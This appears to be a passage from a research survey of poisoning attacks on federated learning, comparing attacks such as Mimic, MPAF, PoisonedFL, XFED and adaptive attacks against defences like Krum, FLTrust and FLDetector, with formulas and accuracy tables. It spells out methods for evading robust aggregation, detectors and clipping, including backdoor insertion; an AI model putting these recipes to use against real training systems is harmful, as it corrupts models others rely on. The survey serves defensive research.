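This reasoning is sound for IID data, which is how Zheng and colleagues divided Purchase. With non-IID data, each client's local steps also move it towards its own optimum. Those differences persist and grow along with the mean, so the attacker should have more room to deviate within the spread. The argument also covers only one of the three directions. The vector −σ does not oppose the mean, and its effect accumulates over rounds.

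Failure against the plain average doesn't show that min-max would fail against a robust rule, either. Plain averaging was the best defence against A Little Is Enough, and it also held up better than two robust rules in *FedReview*'s own results. When malicious clients sent −3x̄ on Purchase, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 62.3% with the plain average, from 85.3% to 48.6% with the median and from 81.7% to 26.3% with Multi-Krum. The λ of 3 in that attack is only slightly above the range min-max reached.

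Other evidence suggests that reducing noise is not enough to stop this kind of attack. In experiments by Özfatura and colleagues, clients sent momentum, which reduces noise much as local steps do. A shift of 0.5σ to 1σ, about what min-max would allow, still cut accuracy from 88.5% to between 33% and 54% with five of the six robust rules. However, the clients took only one local step per round, so this tests the effect of local steps only indirectly. Fang and colleagues' attack on the median still worked with ten local steps. The objection therefore holds for undefended training on IID data, but there is little reason yet to extend it to robust rules.

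### Mimic

The attacks so far send vectors that no honest client would have computed. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, avoid even that. In their Mimic attack, all malicious clients choose one honest client i* and send an exact copy of its update:

x′ = xᵢ*

A filter that uses only the updates cannot distinguish the copies from the original. The attack does harm by giving one client's data too much weight, so it depends on clients having different data.

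Suppose ten honest clients send +1 and ten send −1, so the true mean is 0. Five malicious clients copy a client that sent +1. The plain average rises to 0.2, but the median becomes 1 and stays there in every round that the attacker copies the same client. The median does not reflect the half of the honest clients that sent −1. Krum and the geometric median also return 1, because they too return a point typical of the majority.

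The experiment on MNIST had 25 clients, five of them malicious. Accuracy in percent was:

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centered clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Every robust rule does worse than the plain average on non-IID data. The copying may not account for all of the loss. In a separate test with 20 honest clients, no attacker and some digits much rarer than others, the median reached 80.4% accuracy on non-IID data and the plain average 98.8%. The model trained with the median had learned to recognise only the two or three most common digits.

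Mimic requires the attacker to see another client's update before sending their own, which is more access than A Little Is Enough needs. Copying the same client every round also requires that client to keep taking part, so Mimic suits cross-silo systems better than cross-device ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups of s and applies its usual rule to the group averages. The variance of these averages is smaller than that of single updates by a factor of s. But one malicious client is enough to corrupt a group. If 25 clients are split into 13 groups of at most two, five malicious clients can corrupt five groups, which raises the malicious share from 20% to 38%.

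*Fixing by Mixing* adds that the benefit of bucketing holds only on average. In some rounds the random groups are as different from each other as the original updates, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, doesn't depend on how the updates are shuffled. In the paper's experiments, it kept the aggregate consistently closer to the honest mean than bucketing did.

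## Attacks that need less knowledge or less coordination

Nearly all the attacks so far start from honest updates, either everyone's or those of the captured clients, and most have all malicious clients send the same vector or near-copies of it. Both requirements make an attack harder to carry out. To see an honest update, the attacker has to take over a real device with real data on it. To agree on a common vector, the captured devices have to exchange information in every round.

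*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes a split in research over how attackers gain control of clients. Some work assumes that the attacker compromises under 1% of the genuine clients. Other work assumes that the attacker adds many fake clients (over 10%), for example by running phone emulators on a single computer. Fake clients are cheap if the system admits them, but they hold no data, so the attacker has no honest updates to imitate.

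### Pulling the global model towards a bad one

A fake client still receives the global model, and that is all Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, use. The attacker picks a base model w̃ that has the right architecture and low accuracy, such as one with random weights. In every round, each fake client sends

x′ = λ(w̃ − wₜ)

with λ set to one million by default. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule, the learning rate or anyone's data.

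Cao and Gong also tried two simpler attacks that need the same knowledge. In one, the fake clients send scaled random noise. In the other, they send −λ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁), on the assumption that the next honest step will resemble the last one. Both attacks had little effect on the median and the trimmed mean. Cao and Gong suspected that the fake updates pointed in different directions in different rounds and cancelled out. Using a fixed base model is meant to prevent this.

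In their experiments, 1,000 genuine clients and usually 100 fake ones took part in every round. They call this 10% because they divide by the number of genuine clients, but it is 9.1% of all clients. With the plain average, ten fake clients were enough to reduce accuracy to random guessing on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Purchase. When the server used the trimmed mean and knew how many values to trim, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32% and 250 lowered it by 49%. The simpler attacks lowered it by at most 4% with 100 fake clients.

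Under the plain average, MPAF moves the global model far past the base model. On MNIST, the server multiplies the average by a learning rate of 0.01, so with λ = 10⁶, 100 fake clients out of 1,100 move the model by 0.01 × (100/1,100) × 10⁶ ≈ 909 times its distance from the base model. Under the trimmed mean, the size of λ stops mattering once the fake values lie beyond the honest ones, and MPAF then works like the directed deviation attack with a different direction.

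Cao and Gong also had the server clip every update before applying the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, the best clipping threshold gave 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% without attack or clipping. Tighter clipping narrowed the gap between accuracy with and without the attack, but mostly because it also lowered accuracy when nobody attacked.

### Keeping one direction for the whole of training

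Xie and colleagues counted sign flips for MPAF, as they had for the directed deviation attack. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, more than 35% of the signs flipped between consecutive rounds throughout training. This is surprising because MPAF has a fixed target, so a sign can change only when the parameter crosses its target value. Many parameters may have been close to their targets and kept overshooting them, which would explain the flips.

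Their own attack, PoisonedFL, has no target to overshoot. The attacker draws a random vector s once, with +1 or −1 for every parameter, and pushes along it until training ends. If gₜ = wₜ₊₁ − wₜ is the change to the global model in round t, the goal is to

maximise ‖Σₜ gₜ‖ subject to sign(Σₜ gₜ) = s

The attacker can't compute future rounds, so they try to make each gₜ large and give it the same signs as s. This direction doesn't depend on the loss. The attack works because a network moved far enough in a random direction ends up close to random guessing. On CIFAR-10, six different choices of s all left accuracy below 20%, whether the defence was norm clipping, FLTrust or FLAME.

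All fake clients in a round send

x′ₜ = c · ‖gₜ₋₁‖ · (v ⊙ s)

where ⊙ multiplies parameter by parameter and v is a vector of length 1 with no negative entries. The attacker computes both v and c from the global models:

- **The relative sizes, v.** The attacker takes the last change gₜ₋₁, subtracts their own last update rescaled to the same length, and keeps the absolute values. Parameters that honest clients seem to move a lot then get a bigger push, which makes the fake updates look less odd.
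- **The overall size, c.** This starts at 8. The attacker counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of s over the last 50 rounds. If the server were discarding all the fake updates, each parameter would match with probability one half. Unless the count is significantly higher than that at the 1% level, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

The test is easy to pass, because in a model with a million parameters only 50.12% of the signs need to match. The attacker therefore backs off only when almost none of the attack seems to be getting through. A c of 8 is also very aggressive. If a sixth of the clients are fake and the server uses the plain average, their contribution alone is 8/6 times as long as the previous change, so the changes can grow by about a third every round.

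The main experiments had exactly that share, with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The server sampled a tenth of them in each round, so about 24 of the 144 participants were fake. Besides the defences described earlier, Xie and colleagues tested FLAME, which clusters the clients' models by direction and drops suspicious clusters, and FLCert, which trains ten models on separate groups of clients and lets them vote. Test accuracy on non-IID Fashion-MNIST, in percent, was:

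| Defence | No attack | Directed deviation, full knowledge | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.0 | 66.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 | 21.9 |
| Median | 79.4 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 12.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.6 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 14.6 |
| Norm clipping | 84.4 | 71.2 | 56.3 | 13.7 |
| FLTrust | 83.3 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 11.6 |
| FLAME | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 28.1 |
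| FLCert | 82.5 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 28.1 |
| FLDetector | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 10.0 |

PoisonedFL breaks every defence in the table, while the older attack does modest damage even when the attacker sees every honest update. On CIFAR-10, fake clients numbering 5% of the genuine clients were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

The results against the trimmed mean give the clearest evidence that the fixed direction is responsible. Xie and colleagues also tested a version of PoisonedFL with a very large constant size, which did about as well as the standard version against this rule on CIFAR-10. That version and the two older attacks all place every malicious value beyond the honest ones, so they shift the aggregate equally far in each round and differ only in direction. Yet accuracy fell from 65% to 50% under the directed deviation attack, 32% under MPAF and 10% under PoisonedFL.

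The Purchase dataset is an exception. With the trimmed mean, the directed deviation attack reduced accuracy to 30% and PoisonedFL reduced it to 46%, although PoisonedFL moved the model more than ten times as far from its starting point. Moving the model a short distance in a direction based on the gradient can therefore do more harm than moving it much further in a random direction. But the attacker needs some knowledge of the honest updates to choose that direction, and PoisonedFL assumes no such knowledge.

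On the Purchase dataset, about 32% of the fake updates passed Multi-Krum and 44% passed FLAME, enough for the damage to accumulate. FLTrust gave fake updates about the same average weight as honest ones. FLDetector failed because PoisonedFL's updates are very predictable.

This regularity should make fake clients easy to catch, so Xie and colleagues built detectors for it. One counts how many signs in each client's update change from round to round, which is zero for PoisonedFL. It worked until the attacker began flipping about 8% of the signs at random each round. Another looks for groups of nearly identical updates, and the attacker defeated it by adding noise slightly larger in magnitude than the update. Both detectors follow individual clients over many rounds, which a cross-device server can't do without client identifiers.

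### Supplying the missing data

Fake clients can also run the older attacks if the attacker can obtain data for them. Xie and colleagues reconstructed training images from the global models of 40 clean rounds. The images were good enough that a classifier trained on the reconstructed MNIST digits reached 90% accuracy on real ones. The fake clients then trained on the images and used the resulting updates in place of honest ones.

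Against the trimmed mean, the directed deviation attack worked almost as well when the attacker couldn't see the real updates. It lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 94.5%, compared with 94.3% with full knowledge. Against the median, the attack lost its effect without full knowledge, and accuracy stayed at 95.3%.

Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attack in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and uses the generated images as training data for many fake clients. All of them then run the version of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack built for the server's aggregation rule. The attacker needs fewer compromised devices than in the usual partial-knowledge setting, but still has to obtain some real data and know the aggregation rule.

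### Malicious clients that never communicate

*XFED* removes the need for infected devices to coordinate. The attacker spreads malware to many real devices. Each device then computes its own malicious update without contacting the others or a central controller, using only its own data, its training code and the global models it has received.

The infected client trains honestly, then moves the result backwards:

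x′ᵢ = xᵢ − μ · xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖

A second version subtracts an equal amount from every parameter according to its sign, and usually does less damage. To choose μ, the client looks at how the global model changed in the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change plus four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds can't distort. μ is the length of the resulting vector. This assumes that past changes show how large a change the server will accept. The factor of four is a sensible choice. With FLAME on MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy by 34 points with a factor of 0, 79 with a factor of 4 and 2 with a factor of 100.

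By the paper's definitions, xᵢ is the client's whole local model, so the formula shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero. This would explain how clients that never communicate can push the global model in the same direction. After a little local training, their models are still close to the global model, so they shrink in nearly the same direction, which barely changes between rounds. If the formula were applied to the difference xᵢ − wₜ instead, it would only shorten or reverse each client's own noisy update. The paper also mentions a direction in gradient space, so it is not entirely clear which version its experiments used.

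The default experiments are cross-silo, with a fifth of the clients malicious and mostly IID data. For Fashion-MNIST there were 40 clients, eight of them malicious, and training lasted 250 rounds. Four of the defences are new here. Clipped clustering caps the length of each update and averages the larger of two clusters, SignGuard clusters updates by their shares of positive and negative signs, FreqFed looks for unusual frequency patterns, and FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. Accuracy in percent, calculated from the reported losses, was:

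| Defence | No attack | XFED | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.0 | 29.7 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Median | 84.4 | 66.1 | 82.9 | 63.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.0 | 65.1 | 82.6 | 58.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.3 | 74.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| Clipped clustering | 83.9 | 63.9 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| SignGuard | 83.6 | 48.4 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| FLTrust | 83.3 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
| FreqFed | 83.1 | 16.7 | 80.7 | 79.9 |
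| FoolsGold | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| FLAME | 83.5 | 16.0 | 80.9 | 79.4 |

XFED is most damaging to defences that try to discard whole malicious updates, such as FLAME and FreqFed. These defences place no other limit on updates that look normal enough to pass. XFED does far less damage to the simple median, and PoisonedFL is stronger than XFED against both the median and the trimmed mean.

FLTrust is the most reliable defence in *XFED*, as long as the server's clean data are balanced. When 70% of the server's Purchase examples came from a single class, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9%, and the XFED attack lowered it by another 14.8 points.

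Some of the paper's baseline results may be unreliable. For min-max and A Little Is Enough on Fashion-MNIST, two different networks have losses identical to two decimals under each of the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Separate runs would be very unlikely to match this closely. The results for XFED, MPAF and PoisonedFL differ between the networks.

XFED also needs the recent history of the global model. A hospital that takes part in every round has this history, but a phone in the old Gboard system, which contributed to about two rounds on average, would have had almost none.

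### Hiding the attack in a small subnetwork

In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present an add-on to existing attacks that changes less of the update but requires the same attacker knowledge. They point out that most attacks alter all parameters, even though many have little effect on the model's output, and that altering those makes the update more conspicuous for little gain.

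The method has three stages:

1. The attacker chooses a thin path through the network, the "pill". It contains one neuron (or one channel, in a convolutional layer) per layer, except in the last two layers, where it has one for each class. The search starts from a random neuron and moves to the neuron in the next layer with the largest total weight from those already chosen.
2. The attacker runs an existing attack, such as min-max, but keeps its result only for the parameters on this path.
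3. The attacker inserts these values into an otherwise honest-looking update, the mean of what the captured clients would normally have sent. They also push the connections between the path and the rest of the network towards zero, so that honest training can't easily repair it. Finally, they rescale both parts to bring the update's direction and distance closer to those of honest updates.

The third stage needs the honest updates of all captured clients in every round, so the method requires both partial knowledge and coordination.

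Guo and colleagues tested it on Fashion-MNIST with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. With IID data, accuracy in percent was:

| Defence | No attack | Min-max | Min-max with pill | Directed deviation | Directed deviation with pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.1 | 81.7 | 29.8 | 75.7 | 38.2 |
| FLTrust | 89.3 | 89.0 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 42.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.5 | 56.9 | 33.2 | 86.1 | 36.2 |
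| Bulyan | 89.5 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Median | 87.7 | 81.7 | 48.6 | 82.6 | 54.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.4 | 78.2 | 68.6 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| FLDetector | 88.5 | 17.5 | 22.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

The directed deviation columns use the version built for the trimmed mean. The pill helps most against Multi-Krum, the median and the plain average, and adds little against the trimmed mean. It sometimes weakens an attack. For example, reversing the sign of the updates left the plain average with 5.7% accuracy without the pill and 33.3% with it. With only five malicious clients, min-max with the pill cut Multi-Krum's accuracy to 63.9%, while the trimmed mean kept 85.0%.

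They also ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and added two more defences, FLAME and DnC. With IID data, DnC was the most robust defence. Its accuracy was 56% without an attack and 46% to 49% under the four pill attacks, while Multi-Krum's fell from 50% to between 8% and 12%.

The gain from the pill depends partly on how weak the original attacks were in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum's accuracy was four points higher under plain min-max than without an attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured a 27.8-point loss with the same attack, dataset, defence and malicious share, but their model was better, reaching 67.6% accuracy without an attack.

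### Knowledge required, side by side

Four of the five attacks below have a result on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, so the table uses that as its example:

| Attack | What the attacker must see | What malicious clients must share | Malicious share of all clients | Clients per round and data | Accuracy without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPAF | The current global model | The base model, once | 9.1% | 1,100, non-IID | 85% → 68%, with the best clipping |
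| PoisonedFL | The global models of successive rounds | The vector s, once | 16.7% | 144, non-IID | 85% → 15% |
| XFED | The same, plus each client's own data | Nothing beyond the program | 20% | 40, IID | 84% → 65% |
| Min-max with pill | The global model and the captured clients' data and honest updates | Updates, in every round | 20% | 50, IID | 89% → 69% |
| Hybrid | The global model, data from a few real clients and the aggregation rule | Generated data or updates | Varies | Tested on other datasets | – |

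XFED's advantage looks smaller in the third column than in its description. An attacker could build MPAF's base model or PoisonedFL's vector s into the malware in advance, and each client would then need only the global models to compute its update. Neither attack would need communication during training, though PoisonedFL's clients would have to take part often enough to see successive models.

The last column can't be used to rank the attacks. When *XFED* reran MPAF with 40 clients and IID data, MPAF did only 1.5 points of damage to the trimmed mean, although in that column MPAF appears to do nearly as much damage as XFED with half the share of malicious clients.

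PoisonedFL shows how far such reruns can diverge. Both papers tested it on Purchase with evenly distributed data and fake clients they describe as 20%, and reported these losses in points of accuracy:

| Defence | Xie and colleagues, 1,440 clients | *XFED*, 100 clients | *XFED*, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 53.8 | 35.7 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.5 | 43.0 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 62.5 | 4.7 | 41.4 |
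| FLTrust | 45.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| FLAME | 15.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The results for the median and the trimmed mean roughly agree. Multi-Krum fails only in the two cross-device experiments, which is consistent with Xie and colleagues having designed PoisonedFL mainly for that setting. The results for FLTrust conflict even in that setting. Training length may be part of the reason, because the effect of PoisonedFL builds up over time, and Xie and colleagues trained for thousands of rounds, whereas *XFED* stopped after 500. The server's clean dataset also differed, with 200 examples in Xie and colleagues' experiments and 100 in *XFED*, but the smaller one gave better protection.

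## Attacks designed for one particular defence

In separate experiments on Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust kept 89% accuracy under min-max but fell to 12% under PoisonedFL. It would have seemed robust if tested only against min-max. A robust defence must withstand every update an attacker could send, but tests against existing attacks cover only a few of these updates. Designers also tuned most of those attacks against other defences.

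An adaptive attack starts from the defence itself. The attacker writes the defence's acceptance test as a constraint and looks for the most harmful update that satisfies it:

maximise harm(x′) subject to T(x′) ≤ threshold

Here T is whatever the server measures, such as an update's length, its distance from other updates or its gap from a prediction. The attacker can fix a direction and search for the largest step that keeps T within the limit, as the min-max attack does. They can also train a harmful model and pull it back within the limit after every training step, or add T to the training loss as a penalty.

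Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed attacks specifically against Krum and Bulyan. Later defences withstood those attacks, so researchers had to design new ones against these defences.

### Why centered clipping looked robust

Centered clipping did well against A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, argue that this gave a false sense of security, because both attacks aim at the wrong point. They start from the current honest mean x̄ and add a push Δ, but the server clips around the previous aggregate v. Measured from v, the malicious update is

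x′ − v = (x̄ − v) + Δ

If the malicious update is further than τ from v, clipping shrinks both the attacker's push and the movement from v towards the honest mean x̄. Suppose x̄ lies 3 units from v, the push is 1 unit at right angles to the line between them, and τ = 1. The clipped update then contains only 0.32 units of the push, along with 0.95 units of movement towards x̄, which helps training.

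Relocated orthogonal perturbation starts from the clipping centre, v, and adds a push at right angles to it. The attacker can estimate v from the change in the global model and the learning rate. If the push is no longer than the clipping radius, τ, clipping leaves the malicious update unchanged. The server then uses the poisoned aggregate as the clipping centre in the next round. The attack also worked against the geometric median and the trimmed mean.

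Checking the direction of updates wouldn't help the server much. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the malicious updates had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the previous aggregate, compared with 0.2 for the honest mean, so the honest clients looked more suspicious.

The same experiments confirm that keeping the same direction across rounds matters. When Özfatura and colleagues reversed the sign of the A Little Is Enough perturbation every other round, a model trained with the trimmed mean converged normally.

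### Staying close to FLDetector's prediction

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its last one and flags clients whose updates are far from the prediction. Khan and colleagues have the malicious client compute the same prediction and add a push P:

x′ = xᵢᵗ⁻¹ + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) + P,  P = r̄ · D/‖D‖

FLDetector then measures a gap of exactly ‖P‖. The attacker sets this length to r̄, the average gap between clients' real and predicted updates, and chooses the direction D from those that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried.

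An attacker can easily reproduce FLDetector's prediction. *FedRecover* (2022) notes that FLDetector uses the same curvature estimate H for all clients. FLDetector calculates H from global models and aggregated updates, and an attacker who knows the learning rate can work out both from the models the server sends. Only r̄ depends on the honest updates, and captured clients could estimate it by training honestly.

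The test also limits only how much an update changes from one round to the next. It compares the malicious client's update with xᵢᵗ⁻¹, that client's own previous update, so changes in the same direction can add up over many rounds. After ten rounds, the update could be about ten typical honest gaps from where it started, although no single gap was unusual.

With 20% of the clients malicious, FLDetector made these errors:

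| Dataset | Malicious clients missed, FedSGD | Honest clients removed, FedSGD | Malicious clients missed, FedAvg | Honest clients removed, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the adaptive attack, FLDetector missed every malicious client on FEMNIST, but it had also missed them all in an earlier test without that attack, in which Khan and colleagues added slight noise to the features or labels. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often fails against existing attacks when client data are non-IID. MNIST gives clearer evidence of the adaptive attack's effect, because FLDetector made no errors there in the earlier test.

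The attacker also benefits when the server wrongly removes honest clients. On MNIST with FedSGD, the server removes 36 of the 80 honest clients and keeps all 20 malicious ones, so the malicious share of clients rises from 20% to 31%.

These results measure evasion, which isn't the same as harm, since a malicious client that behaved honestly would also evade detection. Khan and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy only indirectly, through FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model after a detector has identified the malicious clients. They set the detector's error rates by hand, and when it missed 30% of malicious clients and removed 30% of honest ones, the repaired FEMNIST model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack.

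*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker knows neither the defence nor the honest updates. The attacker moves each poisoned update towards an honest one until it meets the min-max condition. Against FLDetector on Fashion-MNIST, 5% malicious clients were enough to make the final model misclassify 86% of inputs with the trigger. Honest and malicious clients had similar suspicion scores, so the server could not separate them into two groups. The attack was not tailored to FLDetector, because Yang and colleagues found the defence's use of past rounds hard to include in the optimisation.

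### Clipping is not an acceptance test

For untargeted attacks, Yang and colleagues studied a clipping rule. The malicious client starts from an honest update g and pushes against its signs:

x′ = g − γ · sign(g), with the largest γ for which ‖x′‖ ≤ τ

The defence tested under the name centered clipping is norm clipping, because it measures each update's length from zero instead of from the previous aggregate. The results therefore provide little evidence about the method that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed.

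On Fashion-MNIST with τ = 10, A Little Is Enough did no damage even when 20% of the 50 clients were malicious, and accuracy stayed at 84%. The tailored attack reduced it to 40%.

They also tested an attacker who doesn't know τ and aims for some other length. With 20% malicious clients who see the honest updates, accuracy in percent was:

| Server's τ | Dataset | No attack | Attacker stays within τ | Attacker aims for length 1,000 |
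|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST | 81 | 79 | 77 |
| 1 | Fashion-MNIST | 84 | 73 | 75 |
| 10 | Fashion-MNIST | 84 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 32 | 9 |
| 10 | CIFAR-10 | 66 | 11 | 13 |

Ignoring the limit τ on update length works about as well as respecting it, and sometimes much better. The server shortens a longer update to τ and keeps its direction rather than rejecting it, so the attacker loses nothing by exceeding τ. The honest g also makes up a smaller share of a longer update.

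This may not explain the whole difference. With one malicious client and τ = 10, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 64% when the attacker stayed within the limit and 10% when they aimed for a length of 100. After clipping, both updates should have length 10 and point in similar directions, unless honest updates are nearly that long. The search for γ may have stopped well short of the limit, which would make the tailored attack look weaker than it is.

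A very small τ protects the Fashion-MNIST model but prevents learning altogether on CIFAR-10, so someone who tested only on Fashion-MNIST could have recommended τ = 0.1.

### Training under local differential privacy

In federated learning with local differential privacy, each client randomises its update before sending it, so that the update reveals little to the server about any single training example. Formally, changing one example in a client's dataset may change the probability of sending any particular update by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

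The noise also makes honest updates differ more from each other, which helps an attacker. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, designed adaptive attacks for this setting. Malicious clients take training steps that increase the loss on their own data, and after each step they move the model back to where the server should accept it.

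Against Multi-Krum, the malicious model must be at least as close to the geometric median of the honest reports as the nearest honest report is. All malicious clients send the same model, as in earlier attacks on Krum.

The experiments used 20 clients with nearly IID data, and the attacker could intercept the honest clients' reports. On Fashion-MNIST with 15% malicious clients, attacks that were not adapted to the defence mostly failed. Under LDPSGD, a protocol that clips gradients and adds Gaussian noise to them, Multi-Krum had an error rate of 22% without an attack. The strongest of four unadapted attacks raised it to 31%, and the other three left it almost unchanged. Under PrivateFL, which adds a private preprocessing layer to each client's model, none of the four raised the error rate by more than about one percentage point.

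The adapted attack had a much larger effect. Under both protocols, error rates exceeded 60% when 15% of clients were malicious and approached 80% when 20% were. The server had set f = 8 although only three or four clients were malicious, so underestimating their number didn't cause the failure. Because this version of Multi-Krum averages only ten models, three malicious models can make up 30% of the average.

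Stronger privacy made the attacks easier. At ε = 0.75, compromising 5 to 10% of clients was enough for a highly effective attack under LDPSGD and PrivateFL. Multi-Krum resisted the attacks better under a third protocol, LDP-FL, which replaces every parameter with one of two permitted values. With LDP-FL, the attacker needed 20 to 25% of the clients for a significant effect on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

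Against the trimmed mean, Wang and colleagues keep every malicious value within the range that would survive trimming, which makes the attack much weaker than it could be. Suppose there are 17 normally distributed honest values and three malicious ones, and the server removes five values from each end. Malicious values at the edge of the surviving range shift the result by about 0.14σ, whereas values beyond all the honest ones would shift it by about 0.25σ, even though the server would delete them.

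The adapted attack had mixed results. On MNIST, it raised the error rate to as much as 90% with 15% malicious clients. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the error rate to over 50%, but an unadapted attack had already reached 56% under PrivateFL. Requiring malicious values to survive the defence suits attacks on rules that discard whole updates, such as Krum. Against clipping and trimming, the attacker should maximise the harm done by the aggregate, whether or not those values survive.

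### Learning the test by trial

An attacker who doesn't know the acceptance test can try to learn it from the global model. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, show this for a backdoor. In each round, the malicious client trains small models with and without the backdoor, then trains a classifier to distinguish their outputs. It applies the classifier to the new global model to estimate whether the server included its last update, and adjusts its training loss:

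loss = L_pois + α · L_prox

L_pois rewards the backdoor and L_prox penalises distance from the previous global model. The weight α is one minus the average estimate over recent rounds, so the client tries harder to stay close to the previous global model when its updates seem to be failing.

Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassified as the attacker intended rose from 1.4% with ordinary data poisoning to 83%. Against the geometric median, it rose only from 43% to 46%, because that defence already let most of the ordinary attack through.

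McGaughey and colleagues used ten clients with IID data, one of them malicious, and gave the server the correct f where the rule needed it. Their results use whichever of three distance measures worked best against each defence. With cosine similarity, the attack on Multi-Krum succeeded only 1.5% of the time, so an attacker who really didn't know the rule could have picked the wrong measure. However, the researchers found that Huber loss, another of the three, was effective against most of the rules.

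### When a defence passes its own adaptive test

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that adaptive backdoor attacks broke every existing defence it evaluated. Papers that attack a defence they introduce can reach more favourable conclusions about it.

*TinyGuard* (2026) compares statistical fingerprints of the clients' updates. Its adaptive attack balances matching an honest fingerprint with pointing the update towards a harmful target. When the attacker prioritised the target, the update's alignment with it was 0.33, but the fingerprint remained detectable. Matching the fingerprint almost perfectly reduced the alignment to 0.07, which the paper describes as comparable to random noise.

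If alignment means cosine similarity, 0.07 is typical of random vectors only in a very small model. Two random vectors with d entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.001 for a million parameters and 0.07 for about 200. In a large model, an alignment of 0.07 would be a consistent push, and such pushes can accumulate over many rounds. A full training run under the constrained attack would show whether they do.

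The server in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) checks whether the importance of the input features has changed since the last round. An attacker who ignored this check reduced accuracy by 32.1%, while one who kept the change below the check's threshold reduced it by 12.3%. The check therefore limits the damage from this attack, but a better search for malicious updates that stay below the threshold might do more.

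### Which attacks strain which assumptions

Every defence relies on some pattern in how honest clients behave, and an attacker can look for harmful updates that fit that pattern. The table also includes attacks from earlier sections.

| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | Attack that strains it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most f clients are malicious | Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean, DnC | Adding fake clients, or attacking in rounds that happen to sample many malicious ones | With one more malicious client than the server allowed for, a trimmed mean fell to 11.5% accuracy on very different client data |
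| Clients have similar data | Most robust aggregation rules | Copying one honest client, or using the wide spread of honest updates as cover | Mimic reduced Krum's accuracy to 37% on non-IID MNIST |
| Malicious updates are far from honest ones | Krum, Multi-Krum, clustering | Moving as far as the distance test allows | The adapted attack of Wang and colleagues raised Multi-Krum's error rate from 22% to over 60% |
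| Honest clients are consistent over time | FLDetector, centered clipping | Following the server's prediction or reference point and adding a small, steady push | FLDetector missed all malicious clients on MNIST |
| The server's data represent the clients' data | FLTrust | Attacking when the server's clean data are skewed | *XFED* cost FLTrust another 14.8 points after skewed data had already lowered its accuracy |

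A defence can rely on several assumptions at once. FLDetector also needs clients to have reasonably similar data, so its failure on FEMNIST doesn't show which assumption did not hold. An experiment can test the assumptions separately by changing one condition at a time, for example by running the adaptive attack on IID and non-IID versions of the same dataset.

### What is fair to the attacker and the defender

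Many evaluations give the attacker more information than a real attacker would have. *ProDiGy* (2025), for example, assumes malicious clients that know the aggregation rule, see all honest updates and coordinate with each other. This is a demanding test of a new defence, but a new attack that succeeds only under these conditions may not work in practice.

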